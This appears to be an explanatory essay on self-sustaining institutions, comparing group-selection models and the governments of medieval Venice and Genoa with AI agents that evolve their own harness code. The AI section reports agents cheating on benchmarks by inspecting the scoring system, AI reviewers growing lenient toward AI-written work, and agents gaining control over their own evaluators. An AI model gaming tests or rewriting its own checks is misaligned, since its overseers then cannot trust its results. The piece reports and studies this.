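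In Powers and Lehmann's model, children inherit their parents' preferences about rules, with occasional random changes. Nobody argues for a rule, predicts its effects or copies a successful neighbour, although Powers and Lehmann describe the group's decision as negotiation. The results were similar when groups adopted the most common preference or followed a single leader. The model therefore supports the idea that competition among groups can favour good rules, but it doesn't show what foresight or persuasion adds.

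### Resource sharing, segmentation and war

Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002), in *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*, explicitly describe a group's institutions as a niche. In their model, published in final form in 2003, altruism is genetic and institutions are cultural. An altruist gives up 1 unit to give another member 2, so altruists earn less than non-altruists in the same group, but groups with more altruists earn more in total.

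Two institutions can reduce the altruists' disadvantage. Under resource sharing, the group pools a fraction *t* of everyone's income and divides it equally. Under segmentation, members have a fraction *s* of their interactions with people of their own type, which is a form of assortment. If *b* is the benefit of an altruistic act and *c* its cost, an altruist falls behind the non-altruists in its group by

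(1 − *t*) × (*c* − *sb*)

With neither institution, the gap is 1 unit. If the group pools 40 per cent of income and a quarter of interactions are between people of the same type, the gap falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units.

Both institutions impose costs on the group. They spread mainly through war. In the basic version, each group has a one-in-four chance per generation of being drawn into a conflict. The group with the higher total income wins and kills the losers, and its descendants occupy both sites and keep its institutions.

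Bowles and colleagues ran the model with each institution switched off in turn, and estimated how strongly selection within groups worked against altruists.

| Institutions free to evolve | Selection against altruists within groups |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.102 |
| Resource sharing only | 0.080 |
| Segmentation only | 0.063 |
| Both | 0.055 |

Segmentation protected altruists more than resource sharing did, and each institution made less difference when the other could also evolve. Altruists averaged about 6 per cent of the population with neither institution and 52 per cent with both. Having both institutions raised the largest group size at which altruists were in the majority from about 8 people to about 21.

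The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, keeping altruists out of the population. The institutions failed to evolve because they were a burden and there were no altruists for them to protect. Altruism and institutions depended on each other, as condition 4 requires.

The relationship was unstable, however. When altruists became very common, they needed less protection from the institutions, which still burdened groups as much as before. Groups with weaker institutions then won more wars, so sharing and segmentation declined, and the number of altruists usually fell sharply afterwards. Recovery depended on a chance increase in one of the institutions.

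It is also uncertain whether the model applies to early humans. With both institutions, altruists remain in the majority only if no more than about 21 per cent of people change groups each generation. Bowles and colleagues cite an average of 22 per cent across thirteen societies, and say the true figure for small bands may be higher. Altruists could keep their majority at higher migration rates if wars were more frequent, but Bowles and colleagues acknowledge that very little is known about war among early humans.

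Both models produce cooperation through differences between groups, but Powers and Lehmann's needs only growth and migration. Their model also includes the punishment of free riders, whereas Bowles and colleagues assume that everyone follows the group's rules because anyone who broke them would be worse off. That assumption leaves out the problem of how a group supplies the resources for enforcement, which pool punishment addresses.

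### Choosing an institution and constructing one

One objection to the laboratory experiment is that the researchers had already built both institutions. They decided that a punishment would cost its target three times what the punisher paid, and their software kept both groups available even when they were empty. Players only moved between existing environments, which Trappes and colleagues call niche choice.

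This objection is right that someone else made the rules, but the players created the norm of punishing within them. An option to punish has no effect until players use it or others expect them to. By making free riding expensive, the first punishers helped create the environment that later players entered.

| Case | Members build it | It lasts | It changes which traits are kept | It keeps its builders and holds the group together |
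|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gürerk's experiment | Only the norm of punishing | The norm for up to 30 rounds, the rules because of the software | Yes, contributions rose with sanctions | Players stayed and contributed, but the support for punishers is less certain |
| Sigmund and colleagues' pool | Members fund it, but its origin is unspecified | Through repeated payments | Yes | Yes, if it also fines those who don't pay for it |
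| Powers and Lehmann's fund | Members pay to form it and set the division | Through renewal each generation | Yes | Yes with many groups, but not with one |
| Bowles and colleagues' institutions | Groups bear the cost, but changes arise at random | Through custom | Yes | For long periods, with repeated breakdowns |

Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest adding options such as central enforcement, reputation systems and the exclusion of free riders. That would test whether players choose peer punishment over stronger alternatives, but it would not fully answer the objection, because players would still be choosing among institutions that researchers had designed.

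A better test would start without sanctions and let players propose rules, vote on them and pay to keep them in force. Once players were cooperating, the researchers could abolish the rules in some groups and keep them in others. If players who lost the rules stopped contributing and then paid to restore them, the rules would have been maintaining their cooperation, but the players would still be willing to rebuild them. To find out whether the rules also preserved that willingness, the researchers could gradually replace the players with newcomers and compare how many newcomers paid for enforcement in groups with and without a history of it.

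The irrigation systems meet the first two conditions without a researcher's help, since the irrigators wrote the rules, created the guards' posts and maintained both for centuries. Their long survival is weaker evidence that they meet the other two. Farmers who depend on the same canal may keep cooperating because they need water and have nowhere else to go. Comparing them with similar communities that abandoned their rules would help show how much the rules contribute.

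## Venice and Genoa

The medieval Italian republics of Venice and Genoa allow a similar comparison, because Venice's rules lasted and Genoa's broke down. Both cities grew rich from trade and were run by leading families, whom they had to stop from fighting over the city. Greif and Laitin (2004) compare the two in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* to explain how an institution can affect its own chances of survival.

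In the eleventh century, the Byzantine Empire claimed Venice and the Holy Roman Empire claimed Genoa, but neither could interfere much in local politics. People had long relied on their clans to defend their wealth and status. A clan was a group of related families with its own fighters and fortified houses.

The clans had good reason to cooperate. Merchants made more money where a foreign ruler granted their city privileges, such as lower customs duties or a quarter in a port. Rulers granted these to cities whose navies they needed or feared, so clans could win many more privileges by pooling their ships and men. But each clan could also use its men to seize the city and keep the profits.

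### How an institution changes its own foundations

Economists often model an institution as an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by departing from the usual behaviour as long as others keep to it. Greif and Laitin call such an institution self-enforcing. The model explains why an institution lasts, but it seems to imply that only an outside shock could change the institution.

Greif and Laitin's solution is to look at how an institution can slowly change conditions that people treat as fixed when they decide how to act, such as the city's wealth, each clan's military strength and people's sense of which group they belong to. They call these conditions quasi-parameters, because they are fixed in the short run but not in the long run. People usually don't respond to small changes in them because they may not notice the changes or understand their importance, and they have no agreed alternative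 to switch to.

An institution is self-reinforcing if these slow changes widen the range of circumstances in which it would be self-enforcing, and self-undermining if they narrow it.

Greif and Laitin illustrate this with two players who repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. Each earns *b* in a round when both cooperate and nothing when neither does. A player who cheats a cooperator earns *b* + *e* in that round, but the two never cooperate again. Let δ be how much a player values the next round's earnings compared with this round's. Cooperation is self-enforcing if

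δ ≥ *e* / (*b* + *e*)

Now suppose that each round of cooperation slightly changes *b*. With *e* = 2, the lowest value of δ that supports cooperation is:

| *b* | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |

If δ is 0.5 and *b* starts at 4 and falls by 0.1 a round, the players cooperate for 21 rounds and then stop. The last fall in *b* is no larger than the others, but it takes *b* past the threshold. Cooperation lasts this long only if the players don't foresee the decline. If they did, each would plan to cheat just before the end, then one round earlier, and so on, so cooperation would never begin.

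An institution can reinforce itself even as each person benefits less from it. Greif and Laitin give the example of a state pension, which helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children. Each pensioner can then expect less from the scheme, but more voters will defend it.

### How Venice weakened its clans

Venice dates from the late seventh century, and for hundreds of years its clans fought over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. From 1032, advisory councils limited the Doge's power, and from 1172 he could not act against his councillors' advice.

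The Venetians also made the office of doge very hard to capture. All adult noblemen could sit in the Great Council, which drew 30 of its members by lot. Nine more rounds of drawing lots and delegating followed before a candidate went to the city's assembly for approval. No family could have more than one member on a committee, and nobody could vote when a relative was being considered. The city had many lesser offices with short terms, so members of many clans could hold one.

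Under other rules, all the important clans shared the profits of political cooperation, whoever held office. Every clan therefore stood to lose if another seized the city, and each expected the rest to unite against any clan that tried.

Under these rules, a clan gained little from fortifying its houses or teaching its sons to put the clan before the city. As clans did less of this, they became less able to overthrow the rules, so the system could survive larger shocks. Clans also had little reason to buy the support of commoners, who, unlike those in Genoa, never became a separate political faction.

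### How Genoa kept its clans strong

Genoa's clans formed a sworn association, the commune, shortly after 1096 and governed through elected consuls. The two strongest clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, kept the peace until 1154 because each could deter the other from attacking.

*Building a State*, a chapter of Greif's 2006 book on institutions, models the costs of this peace. Each new privilege made control of the city more valuable, so both clans had to spend more on fighters to deter each other. Beyond a certain point, a privilege cost a clan more in arms than it earned in trade, so the clan stopped helping to win more of them. Pisa's history supports this. It had at most 60 per cent of Genoa's population, but a single clan dominated it and had no equal to deter. By 1154, Pisa had privileges from Byzantium to Spain, far more than Genoa.

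In 1154, the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps to reclaim the cities of northern Italy. This threat made seizing Genoa less worthwhile for either of its two clans. They shared the consulate for the first time in 49 years, and by 1162 the city had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. In 1164, civil war in Germany kept the emperor away, and the clans went to war with each other.

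This sequence is the best evidence for the theory. Genoa had been at peace without a serious outside threat before 1154, but it could not stay at peace without one after 1164. By then the city was richer and its clans had spent years arming. The emperor's threat acted as a scaffold that left Genoa more dependent on an outside threat, whereas the cells in Doulcier and colleagues' simulations could do without a scaffold once they had lived with it for long enough. However, the threat also made much of the new wealth possible, so the consular system did not undermine itself without outside help.

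The civil wars lasted from 1164 to 1169 and from 1189 to 1194. They ended when another emperor, Henry VI, needed Genoa's fleet to conquer Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part unless the city changed how it was governed, and the emperor's agent proposed a *podestà*, an outsider who would rule on the emperor's behalf. The first died during the campaign. The Genoese chose his successor themselves and kept the office even though the emperor refused to recognize their choice.

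A podestà usually served for one year as military leader, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers and received a high wage if his term ended well. His usefulness depended on being neither too strong nor too weak. Suppose that he has 40 men and each of two clans normally has 100:

| Who attacks | Attacking force | Opposing force |
|---|---|---|
| The podestà, to seize the city | 40 | 200 |
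| One clan, against an equal rival | 100 | 140 |
| One clan, against a rival that has shrunk to 50 men | 100 | 90 |
| A clan that has grown to 150 men | 150 | 140 |

In the first two cases, the attack should fail, so nobody tries it. A clan might instead offer the podestà a bribe to join it. But after winning, the clan could refuse to pay, and he would be too weak to force it to. He therefore did better to help the defenders and collect his wage. The rules also kept him a stranger by barring him and his close relatives from marrying, trading or buying property in Genoa. Auditors examined his conduct for fifteen days after his term, and he then had to stay away for several years.

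The system was very successful at first. Greif estimates that long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3 per cent over the previous three decades. By 1314, it was worth more than 46 times as much as in 1160.

The last two rows of the table show the weakness. A clan was in danger if it shrank and had a chance to take control of the city if it outgrew its rival. Clans therefore went on fortifying their houses, recruiting clients and teaching their members to avenge the family. Some families formed *alberghi*, artificial clans whose members signed a contract and took a common surname. By the fifteenth century, about 30 of these dominated the city. Trade and patronage also enriched commoners, who formed their own armed factions. As the city grew richer, there was more to gain by seizing it, but the podestà could not punish a rebellious clan any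 more severely than before.

The system came under strain at the end of the thirteenth century. In 1311, Genoa submitted to the king of Germany, hoping to restore order, and after 1339 the podestà could no longer keep the peace. Over the next 200 years, Genoa went through 39 revolts and civil wars, and Venice defeated it in 1381. Genoa achieved lasting stability only in 1528, when Andrea Doria founded an aristocratic republic similar to Venice's.

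### Other explanations

Historians had already explained the podestà's success in two other ways. Vito Vitale saw him as a professional administrator and thought the clans kept the peace because cooperation was profitable. Jacques Heers thought the podestà's soldiers imposed peace. Greif replies that cooperation had been profitable under the consuls too, and that a podestà strong enough to impose peace could have made himself dictator. These are good objections to each explanation on its own. But Genoa also faced the Empire, Pisa and Venice as enemies during the following century, and Greif himself argues that outside enemies make peace among clans easier. These enemies may therefore explain part of the podestà's success.

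Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, emphasize the distribution of wealth in Venice. They argue that long-distance trade enriched many merchants, who used their new power in 1032 to stop Doges from passing the office to their heirs and in 1172 to establish a parliament, the Great Council. Their account explains the timing of the first reform better than Greif and Laitin's does. Trade revived after Byzantium regained control of the eastern sea lanes in the 960s, while the decline of Byzantine naval power that Greif and Laitin cite came towards the end of the eleventh century, well after 1032. But Puga and Trefler say little about rivalry between clans, so their account of who gained power is compatible with Greif and Laitin's account of why the clans stopped fighting.

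Between 1297 and 1323, the richest Venetian families made membership of the Great Council hereditary, a change historians call the *Serrata*, or "closure". They then restricted the most profitable trade to council members. Using records of 8,178 seats or members from 1261 to 1296, Puga and Trefler find that the wealthiest families had been losing ground to newcomers. The open system had enriched people who threatened those in charge of it, so in this respect it was undermining rather than reinforcing itself. After the closure, the noble clans remained at peace, but the system lost the openness that had let poorer merchants rise.

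*The secret of Venetian success* (González de Lara, 2008) attributes the city's commercial success to a different institution, which combined public enforcement with reputation so that merchants could credibly promise not to run off with investors' money. This could explain why Venice grew rich without explaining why its clans were peaceful, although fighting among them would have made such promises hard to enforce.

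The two cities may also have differed from the start. Greif and Laitin suggest that military strength and wealth were more evenly spread among Venice's clans, and that the city already had the office of Doge to build on and a series of able leaders. If so, the rules may have lasted because the clans were easier to restrain, not because the rules weakened them. Comparing two cities cannot distinguish between these explanations.

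### What an observer could have seen in advance

Once historians know whether an institution survived or collapsed, they can easily label it self-reinforcing or self-undermining to match. Greif and Laitin concede that their models keep a "tautological residue" until researchers test them on evidence not used to build them. Their broad definition of an institution makes this problem worse. It includes beliefs, norms and organizations as well as rules, so a historian can usually find some element that was growing weaker before a collapse. *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* makes a related criticism, that Greif's framework captures how these elements interact but loses some of the clarity of the economist Douglass North's definition of institutions as rules.

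Some warning signs in Genoa were visible beforehand, however. By 1143, while the city was still at peace, clans were already building fortified enclaves with defensive towers. Merchants also began to do more of their business in private. One scribe's records from 1155 to 1164 show that they signed 88 per cent of their overseas contracts in public places, such as churches and markets. In another scribe's records from 1186, they signed 90 per cent in private places, mainly merchants' houses. The later records date from three years before the second round of civil war but also from after the first, so the change may have been as much a result of past violence as a sign of more to come.

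Marriage could provide a better test, because Greif and Laitin predict that marriages between clans became more common in Venice than in Genoa. Puga and Trefler's data on 6,959 Venetian noble marriages from 1400 to 1599 can't settle this, because they include no Genoese marriages and begin long after the two cities had diverged. The data also complicate the idea that Venetian families lost importance. Nobles relied on relatives and marriage alliances to finance and control the galley trade, so families remained powerful in business even if they no longer fought in the streets.

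In 2004, Greif and Laitin also forecast that the political division between Estonians and Russian speakers in Estonia would weaken, because young Russian speakers had good reasons to learn Estonian and assimilate. They expected tribal divisions in Nigeria to persist, because a group that could show it was distinct could claim its own state and a share of the oil revenue. The forecasts are a fairer test than the medieval cities because they could turn out to be wrong.

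Even reliable warning signs would not reveal when an institution will fail. An observer who saw Genoa's towers in 1200 and predicted the end of the podestà's rule would have waited more than a century to be proved right. Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by recording fortifications, marriages and client networks in many Italian cities, decade by decade, and asking people who don't know the outcomes to predict which governments would break down first.

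### Which organization each city favoured

Both cities meet the first two conditions for a collective that sustains itself. Venetian nobles wrote their own rules and renewed them at each election. The Genoese took over an office that an emperor had proposed, paid for it themselves and kept it for about 150 years.

Here the third condition concerns habits, since people learned loyalty, revenge and trust from those around them. Jansson (2026) describes in *The dynamics of cultural systems* how schools, journals and courts keep some cultural variants in use by enforcing rules and norms that favour them. The governments of Venice and Genoa plausibly did the same by changing what a family gained from being armed.

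Venice probably meets the fourth condition for its nobility. Its rules rewarded families for taking turns in office and for opposing anyone who tried to seize power, and these habits kept the rules in force. There is little evidence, though, that Venetians came to identify more with their city, and Greif and Laitin present this only as likely. After the closure, the rules preserved a narrower collective than before, which excluded most Venetians from power.

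Genoa fails the fourth condition. Under the podestà, families succeeded if they were well armed, loyal to their relatives and quick to take revenge. These traits held together the clans, which are also collectives. The podestà therefore maintained the city while favouring the organization of its clans, much as bacteria can live for a time in a flask that their own acid is making less habitable.

This differs from the free-rider problem because no clan had to shirk. Each could help pay the podestà's wage and obey his rulings while building the towers and alliances that would eventually make him useless. If the Genoese had abolished the office in 1250, the clans would probably have gone back to war. That would have shown that the podestà was keeping the city together, but not that his way of keeping the peace was also making the clans harder to control.

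## AI agents that rewrite their own orchestration code

Some AI agents can edit the program they run in, much as Venice's nobles wrote the rules they lived under. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The harness is the code and text around the model, including the instructions it receives, the tools it can use, the order of the steps and the checks on the result.

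The same model can do much better in one harness than in another. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists results for GPT-5.5 in two harnesses on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark that gives agents a fixed set of automatically scored tasks in web applications such as Gmail. The model passed 86.1 per cent of the tasks in one harness and 53.0 per cent in the other.

If every agent runs the same model and nobody retrains it, only the harness can vary and be inherited. An agent's offspring is a copy of its code with some changes. This meets Lewontin's requirements for evolution by natural selection, because harnesses differ, some pass more tests than others, and each copy keeps most of its parent's code.

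This inheritance differs from genetic inheritance in two ways. An agent can read a record of its failures and write an edit to fix them, whereas mutations arise without regard to need. A new harness can also draw on several lineages. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a system in which several parents share their task records and past edits before proposing new ones.

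When an AI agent edits itself, the same files can hold both its working environment and the code that changes that environment. A termite mound, by contrast, is separate from the genes that influence its construction, so other animals can move in without inheriting the termites' building behavior.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most real systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, test each change instead. Their system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats five steps:

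1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance and having many working offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
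5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The evolved agents could, for example, replace part of a file instead of the whole file, and make several attempts and choose the best. These scores now look low, since every harness that Zhang, Dai and colleagues compare passes more than 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the newer model Claude Opus 4.8.

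The team also disabled parts of the system in turn. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset on which the first agent scored 14 per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

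The third row gives the most direct evidence on whether a harness helps in its own construction. When the first agent made every edit, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. Only 32.5 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. The evolved agents therefore seem to have become better at building new agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, but each weakened version was run only once, so its result could still be unusually good or bad.

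The fifth step directly selects for building by discarding agents that can no longer edit code. Beyond that minimum, selection for building depends on the coding tasks requiring much the same skills as self-editing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent tested on poetry could write better poems without getting better at changing its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore meets the fourth condition largely because people chose a benchmark that tests skills similar to those used in self-editing.

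The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects more directly for good builders by evaluating a parent on the results of its whole line of descent. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 12 of 40, while agent B passes 5 of 10 and its descendants pass 25 of 40. A scores higher individually, but the pooled pass rate is 36 per cent for A's line and 60 per cent for B's, so B is more likely to become a parent again.

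### Edits fitted to one model

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can improve its own harness without help from a stronger model. The system first groups the agent's failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure, and the system tests each edit on two fixed sets of tasks. The model receives evidence only from the first set.

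Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the number of tasks passed in the two sets. The system keeps an edit only if

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

An edit that gains five tasks in one set and loses one in the other therefore fails, although the total has risen.

The researchers tried three models on three benchmarks, and scores rose on both sets in all nine combinations. The overall gains ranged from 3.5 to 40.6 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, the three models ended up with different edits:

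| Model | Score before and after | Main edits kept |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | Create the required file early, format images correctly, change course after 50 tool messages |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | Check for missing software first, limit exploration to three steps in a row, never repeat a failed command unchanged |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | Make installed tools available in later sessions, move sooner from exploring to building |

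The improvement on the second set is weaker evidence than it looks. The system uses that set in every round to decide which edits to keep, so an edit can survive by luck. The set is also small. The reported percentages imply 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax's rise from 40.5 to 61.9 per cent amounts to nine more successful attempts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the edits are specific to each model. The edits address different weaknesses, but advice such as creating the required file early might help any model. Testing this requires moving a harness from one model to another.

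### Selection among harnesses

DarwinX evolves the harness of Salesforce's agent Monet. It keeps an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but also tries to merge harnesses that solve different tasks. Zhang and colleagues say they mean the "natural selection" in their title literally.

An offspring harness must improve on its parent without losing much of what the parent could do. For each task, the system subtracts the parent's success rate from the offspring's. The net gain *g* is the sum of all these changes, and the regression *R* is the sum of the sizes of the losses. The offspring passes the first screening if *g* > 0 and *R* is no larger than a set tolerance. Suppose the parent succeeds at three tasks 100, 60 and 0 per cent of the time, and the offspring 80, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. Then *g* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.2, so the offspring passes if the tolerance is at least 0.2. It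 must also pass further tests before it can produce offspring.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, evolution raised Monet's score with GPT-5.5 from 75.5 to 83.2 per cent. All seven skills that evolution added help the agent check its work, for example against the task's requirements. But the final score came from the same tasks used for evolution.

The test on WebArena-Infinity was stricter. The harness evolved on 300 artificial tasks, with another AI model judging the results, and was then tested on 1,260 different tasks with automatic checks. The team also audited how the agent reached its answers, because an agent that can write code inside a browser can cheat, for instance by looking at the test's scoring system.

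| | Before evolution | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic check | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Passed without an invalid method | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| Runs with an invalid method | 293 | 17 |

Cheating nearly disappeared, even though selection for high scores could easily have favoured it. Zhang and colleagues caution that safeguards in the software may have contributed to this, along with the new harness. Their audit also relied partly on an AI judge.

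The evidence for merging is weaker. On another command-line benchmark, TerminalWorld, the original harness solved 25 of 41 new tasks, four specialized harnesses solved between 24 and 27, and a merged one solved 28. The merged harness's three-task gain over the original could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.45). On WebArena-Infinity, the system rejected every merger it tried.

### A harness that several agents share

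The agents described so far each edited a harness for their own use. In *EvolveNet* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several agents improve one harness together. A server sends the same harness to each agent, which adapts it to a different kind of task. The server then compares the edited versions with the original and uses a language model to combine them. The server can apply a change to all tasks, restrict it to the kind of task it came from, or reject it. If the combined harness does at least as well as the old one on a separate set of tasks, every agent receives it for the next round.

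After three rounds with five clients, the shared harness passed 68.5 per cent of 200 data-science tasks, compared with 55.5 per cent for the original harness and 59.5 per cent when the best client's version was adopted in each round. In the last round examined in detail, the clients together solved 20 new tasks. No single client solved more than 12 of them, while the combined harness solved 18. The shared harness also did best on the other four benchmarks, though three of these had only 30 or 40 tasks.

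The shared harness is a public good, and some users benefit without contributing. No client trained on tasks for the PyTorch software library, yet agents using the harness solved 10 of 15 such tasks after it evolved, up from 8 before. Free riding can't spread, however, because the researchers make every client search for improvements. A client can't save computing time by leaving the search to others, the way a sociable weaver can save effort by leaving others to work on the thatch. If each client belonged to a company that paid for its own search, free riding could become a problem.

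Nie and colleagues also provide a way to measure how earlier building affects later selection. Let *J*(*A*) be the expected score of a harness containing a set of changes *A*. The gain from adding change *i* is

*g*ᵢ(*A*) = *J*(*A* with *i*) − *J*(*A*)

and the interaction between *i* and another change *j* is

*I*ᵢⱼ(*A*) = *g*ᵢ(*A* with *j*) − *g*ᵢ(*A*)

Suppose a routine for retrying failed commands adds 6 points to the original harness's score. If another client has already added a check that prevents most of those failures, the routine may add only 2 points, so the interaction is −4. If the routine also slowed the agent down, it might be kept in the first harness but dropped from the second, so the harness changes which traits are kept, as the third condition requires. The interaction is small if the two changes seldom apply to the same task, because its size cannot exceed twice the probability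 that both apply.

*HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent less influence over the whole. Agents work in layers, and each has an optimizer that can see and edit only that agent's harness. The optimizer learns what to improve from the agents in the next layer, which use its agent's output. This is closer to a group whose members adjust to one another, but researchers still arrange the layers.

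### The benchmark as selector

These systems easily meet the first two conditions, because AI agents write the changes and code lasts without upkeep, unlike a mound, which loses soil every year. Whether they meet the fourth condition depends on who or what does the selecting.

In most of these systems, people choose a benchmark and a rule for keeping edits, and neither changes. The benchmark resembles the patches of food in Black and colleagues' model because it is imposed from outside and gives some variants more offspring than others. An agent's code could become excellent at its tasks without the agent having any influence over which tasks it is judged on.

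Without the benchmark, the system could no longer distinguish good edits from bad ones. The harness code would still work, so we would learn little from its survival. *TTHE* (2026) gives an idea of the consequences. In one of its tests, an AI judge chose among finished harnesses without knowing the right answers. The harnesses it picked solved 25 of 50 database questions, whereas the best available choices would have solved 32.

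*Agentic Evolution*, a Microsoft survey of roughly 300 papers, finds a similar pattern more widely. Systems that evolve without human involvement have their strongest reported results where a deterministic test, independent of the system, can check the work. Where agents rely on their own judgements or on a rough proxy for success, improvement slows and can reverse.

Even an independent test can mislead if a harness adapts to the test's particular tasks. In the TerminalWorld experiment, DarwinX raised the score on its training tasks from 50.5 to 100 per cent, but the harness passed only 68.3 per cent of new ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that evolving a harness takes a lot of computation, and that harness evolution did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than simpler methods given a comparable computing budget. But on ARC-AGI-3,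 a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it beat a search baseline by 80 per cent.

DarwinX's comparison does not answer this objection because the unevolved agent never received the budget that evolution had used. The comparison does show that the finished harness uses extra computing mainly on tasks it newly solves.

*Agentic Evolution* argues that people must do the selecting where no reliable test exists. Its review of nearly 100 studies of human learning and work finds that relying on AI without suitable guidance can weaken people's ability to judge results independently. The effect depends on the task and on how people use the AI. If it occurs in people who supervise agents, the agents are changing the people who do the selecting. That would be niche construction, but it would not necessarily favour the harness that caused it, since a less careful supervisor might approve any plausible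 edit.

### Agents that change the tests or the procedure

Some newer systems put more of the process under the agents' control. In *Hyperagents*, one part of the program solves tasks and another edits the whole program, including itself. The editing part developed a lasting memory and a way to track performance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved the program on paper review and robotics tasks, then used it to create agents that grade mathematics. It remained effective, and nearly all the benefit came from the editing part, not the task-solving part.

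This is better evidence of an inherited ability to build than the Darwin Gödel Machine provides, because skill at the old tasks can't explain it. But the researchers fixed the evaluation and, in their main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also lets the AI reviewers that grade the agents' work evolve. One reviewer grades for a set period while rivals compete to replace it. A rival takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

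On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the best agent from this system passed 82.1 per cent of new tasks at low reasoning effort, compared with 75.0 per cent for the best agent from a system with a fixed evaluator. All the evolved agents' scores on this test are multiples of 1/28, so the gap may represent as few as two tasks. In the same experiment, 83 per cent of accepted edits changed code that both the coder and the reviewer used, so the two roles evolved largely through the code they shared.

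Iacob and colleagues found that evolving AI reviewers could also be too lenient towards AI-written papers. They corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. Without some outside standard, a group of writers and reviewers could sustain its organization by approving its own work, regardless of its quality.

| System | What agents can change | What people keep fixed |
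|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark, archive, choice of parents |
| Self-Harness | Specified parts of the harness | Test tasks, acceptance rule |
| DarwinX | Prompts, skills, tools and control flow | Selection procedure, source of scores |
| EvolveNet | A shared harness | Combination procedure, validation tasks |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its editing procedure | Evaluation, usually choice of parents |
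| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, editing procedure and reviewers | Reference examples, scoring and orchestration |

The agents therefore still do not define what counts as success, so the loop is not fully closed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes another step towards closing it, a system called Escher-Loop in which agents improve themselves against a changing benchmark. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that researchers are exploring whether the mechanism of evolution could itself become fully evolvable, and lists keeping such systems safe and controllable among the open challenges.

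### What a change of model or organization costs

If a harness works only with the model it evolved with, changing the model wastes the effort of evolving the harness. Several studies have tested whether a finished harness works with other models without further evolution. They include the Darwin Gödel Machine, *TTHE*, *StarHarness* (2026), *HarnessCompass* (2026), *MemoHarness* (2026) and *VERSE* (2026).

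| Harness | Evolved with | Moved to | Gain over the new model's starting harness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.5 |
| | | o3-mini | 10.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o3-mini | Two Claude models | 1.2 and 1.3 |
| *StarHarness* | GPT-5.4 | Four other models | 10.7 to 46.3 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 |
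| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | 3.8 to 23.3 |
| *TTHE* | DeepSeek | MiMo V2.5 and GPT-5.5 | 24 and 32 |
| *VERSE*, ten software harnesses | A small model | Two larger models | About 0 on average |

Most of the harnesses still helped, which counts against the strong claim that a good harness is specific to one model. *VERSE* suggests that the results vary because fixes for mistakes many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in a command, tend to transfer, but fixes for one model's peculiar habits don't. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, find a similar pattern across programming languages, where a common core transfers but the parts that deal with a language's own tools have to evolve again.

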